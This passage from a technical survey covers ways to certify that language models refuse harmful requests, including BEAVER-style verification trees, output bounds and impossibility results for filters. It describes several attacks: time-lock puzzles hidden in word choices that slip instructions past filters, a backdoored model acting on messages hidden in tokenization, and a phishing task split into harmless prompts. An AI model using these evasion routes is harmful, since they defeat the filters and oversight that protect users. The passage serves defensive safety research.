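The guarantee limits the probability of each individual reply. Harmful instructions can be worded in so many ways that this gives no useful limit on their total probability. If a text has 34 places where either of two synonyms would do, it has about 17 billion versions, so a limit of 10^−10 on each still allows a combined probability of 1. Tokenization makes the problem worse because the formula applies to token sequences, and the model can write the same text as many different sequences.

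The guide model also evaluates a reply without its context. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that may correctly answer "Once a year" to a question about tax reports, and so could give the same answer when asked how often to shower. They also expect that a small guide model often can't distinguish a statement from its opposite, so VALID can keep a model on topic without ensuring that its advice is good. VALID is poorly suited to general assistants because harmful chemistry is written in much the same language as ordinary chemistry.

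### Bounding the replies to one prompt

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, bound the total probability of acceptable replies, which VALID can't do, but for one prompt at a time. They use an oracle, a fixed program that labels each complete reply as acceptable or not. The verifier builds a tree of possible replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and keeps three running totals. After some time they might be:

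```
acceptable replies found      0.70
forbidden replies found       0.05
not yet decided               0.25
```

The probability of an acceptable reply must then lie between 0.70 and 0.95. Further computation narrows this range, and the bounds are valid whenever the verifier stops. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that the verifier needs the fewest forward passes to settle every reply above a given probability if it always extends the most probable one first.

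The tests covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, which are far too large for the interval and linear methods in earlier sections. The verifier took about two minutes per prompt. In a test for toxic language with 300 prompts, a prompt counted as safe if acceptable replies had a probability of at least 90%. For Qwen3 4B, the verifier proved 142 prompts safe and 54 unsafe and left 104 undecided. For Llama 3.3 70B, it proved 279 unsafe and only one safe.

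The replies in these tests had at most 32 tokens, and the computation needed grows quickly with length. The results hold only at temperature 1 and are no more reliable than the oracle. A 10% chance of harm is far too high for many kinds of request.

The biggest limitation of certified refusal is that the method starts from a single tokenized prompt. A 50-character sentence has 10^10 tokenizations, and certifying them separately at two minutes each would take about 38,000 years. An invariance certificate would extend the result for one tokenization to all the others. Suppose the method proved that the canonical prompt leads to harm within 32 tokens at most 2% of the time, and a verifier proved that changing the tokenization shifts the distribution of each next token by at most 0.001 in total variation. Then every tokenization would lead to harm within 32 tokens at most about 5.2% of the time.

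Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so the first token of their output belongs to the reasoning, and a refusal opener there may be absent or meaningless. Wadhwa and colleagues ran their verifier on the answers that followed when the reasoning contained a decision to refuse. In the toxicity test, the verifier proved the answer unsafe in 5.8% of such cases for one model and 3.0% for another. In a test of code, when the draft in the reasoning was secure, the verifier proved the final answer unsafe in 22% and 49% of cases. A refusal score for a reasoning model should apply to the answer, after any reasoning the model might produce.

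Nazeri and colleagues use a similar tree to find a lower bound on the probability of harm. They steer the search toward harmful replies, and each one they find raises the bound. For the question about bomb ingredients, ordinary sampling on the same budget produced no harmful replies and gave a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.052 for the probability of harm. Using the search, they proved that this probability was at least 4 × 10^−7 at temperature 1. Such a bound can only show that a model is not perfectly safe.

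For a chosen way of generating text, *C-SafeGen* (2026) instead provides a high-confidence upper bound on the chance that a guardrail model will flag the output as unsafe. It can also identify settings that keep this risk below a given level. The guarantee doesn't cover harm that the guardrail misses.

### Limits on filtering

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, it is impossible to leave the model unchanged and rely on a filter in front of it or behind it. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computation to solve, even with many processors working in parallel.

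An attacker can get a harmful instruction past a prompt filter by locking it inside a time-lock puzzle. A language model then writes an innocent-looking prompt, encoding the puzzle in its random word choices. The target model recovers the puzzle from those choices, solves it and follows the instruction. If time-lock puzzles exist, no filter that runs much faster than the target model can protect it, because the filter can't solve the puzzle in time or distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

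A related theorem covers output filters. For any model, there is another with a similar running time whose replies are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's replies, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

Like the hardness proofs for tokenization, these theorems are about specially constructed models, and they don't show that filters fail on the models people use. They also don't limit a verifier that has the weights, or affect the narrow task of recognizing T(x), which any program can do by decoding the tokens.

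The first theorem suggests another use for invariance. A 100-character sentence with 10^20 tokenizations can carry about 66 bits of hidden information in the choice of tokens, regardless of its meaning. A model with a deliberate backdoor could follow instructions encoded in that choice. Refusal certificates for harmful strings would not detect this, because the visible text might be harmless, such as a question about the weather. Re-encoding the text removes the hidden message, and an invariance certificate for the harmless string would show that the model doesn't act on such messages.

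### Harm assembled from harmless answers

All these guarantees cover one reply to one prompt, but an attacker can spread a harmful task over several prompts. Suppose a model provably refuses every tokenization of a request to write a phishing email, a message that tricks people into revealing their passwords. The attacker can instead ask for a polite notice about account maintenance, then for advice on making business emails sound urgent, and then for the code for a login page. Each request has ordinary uses, and a helpful model should answer all three.

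An invariance certificate doesn't help against this attack, because the model gives the same answers when the requests are tokenized canonically. VALID and the tree-based verifiers check each reply separately, and no single reply would fail. Certifying that the model refuses the individual requests would be a mistake, since it would make the model useless to people who run real websites. To detect the attack, a service would have to look at what one person has asked over time, but the attacker could split the questions among several accounts or models.
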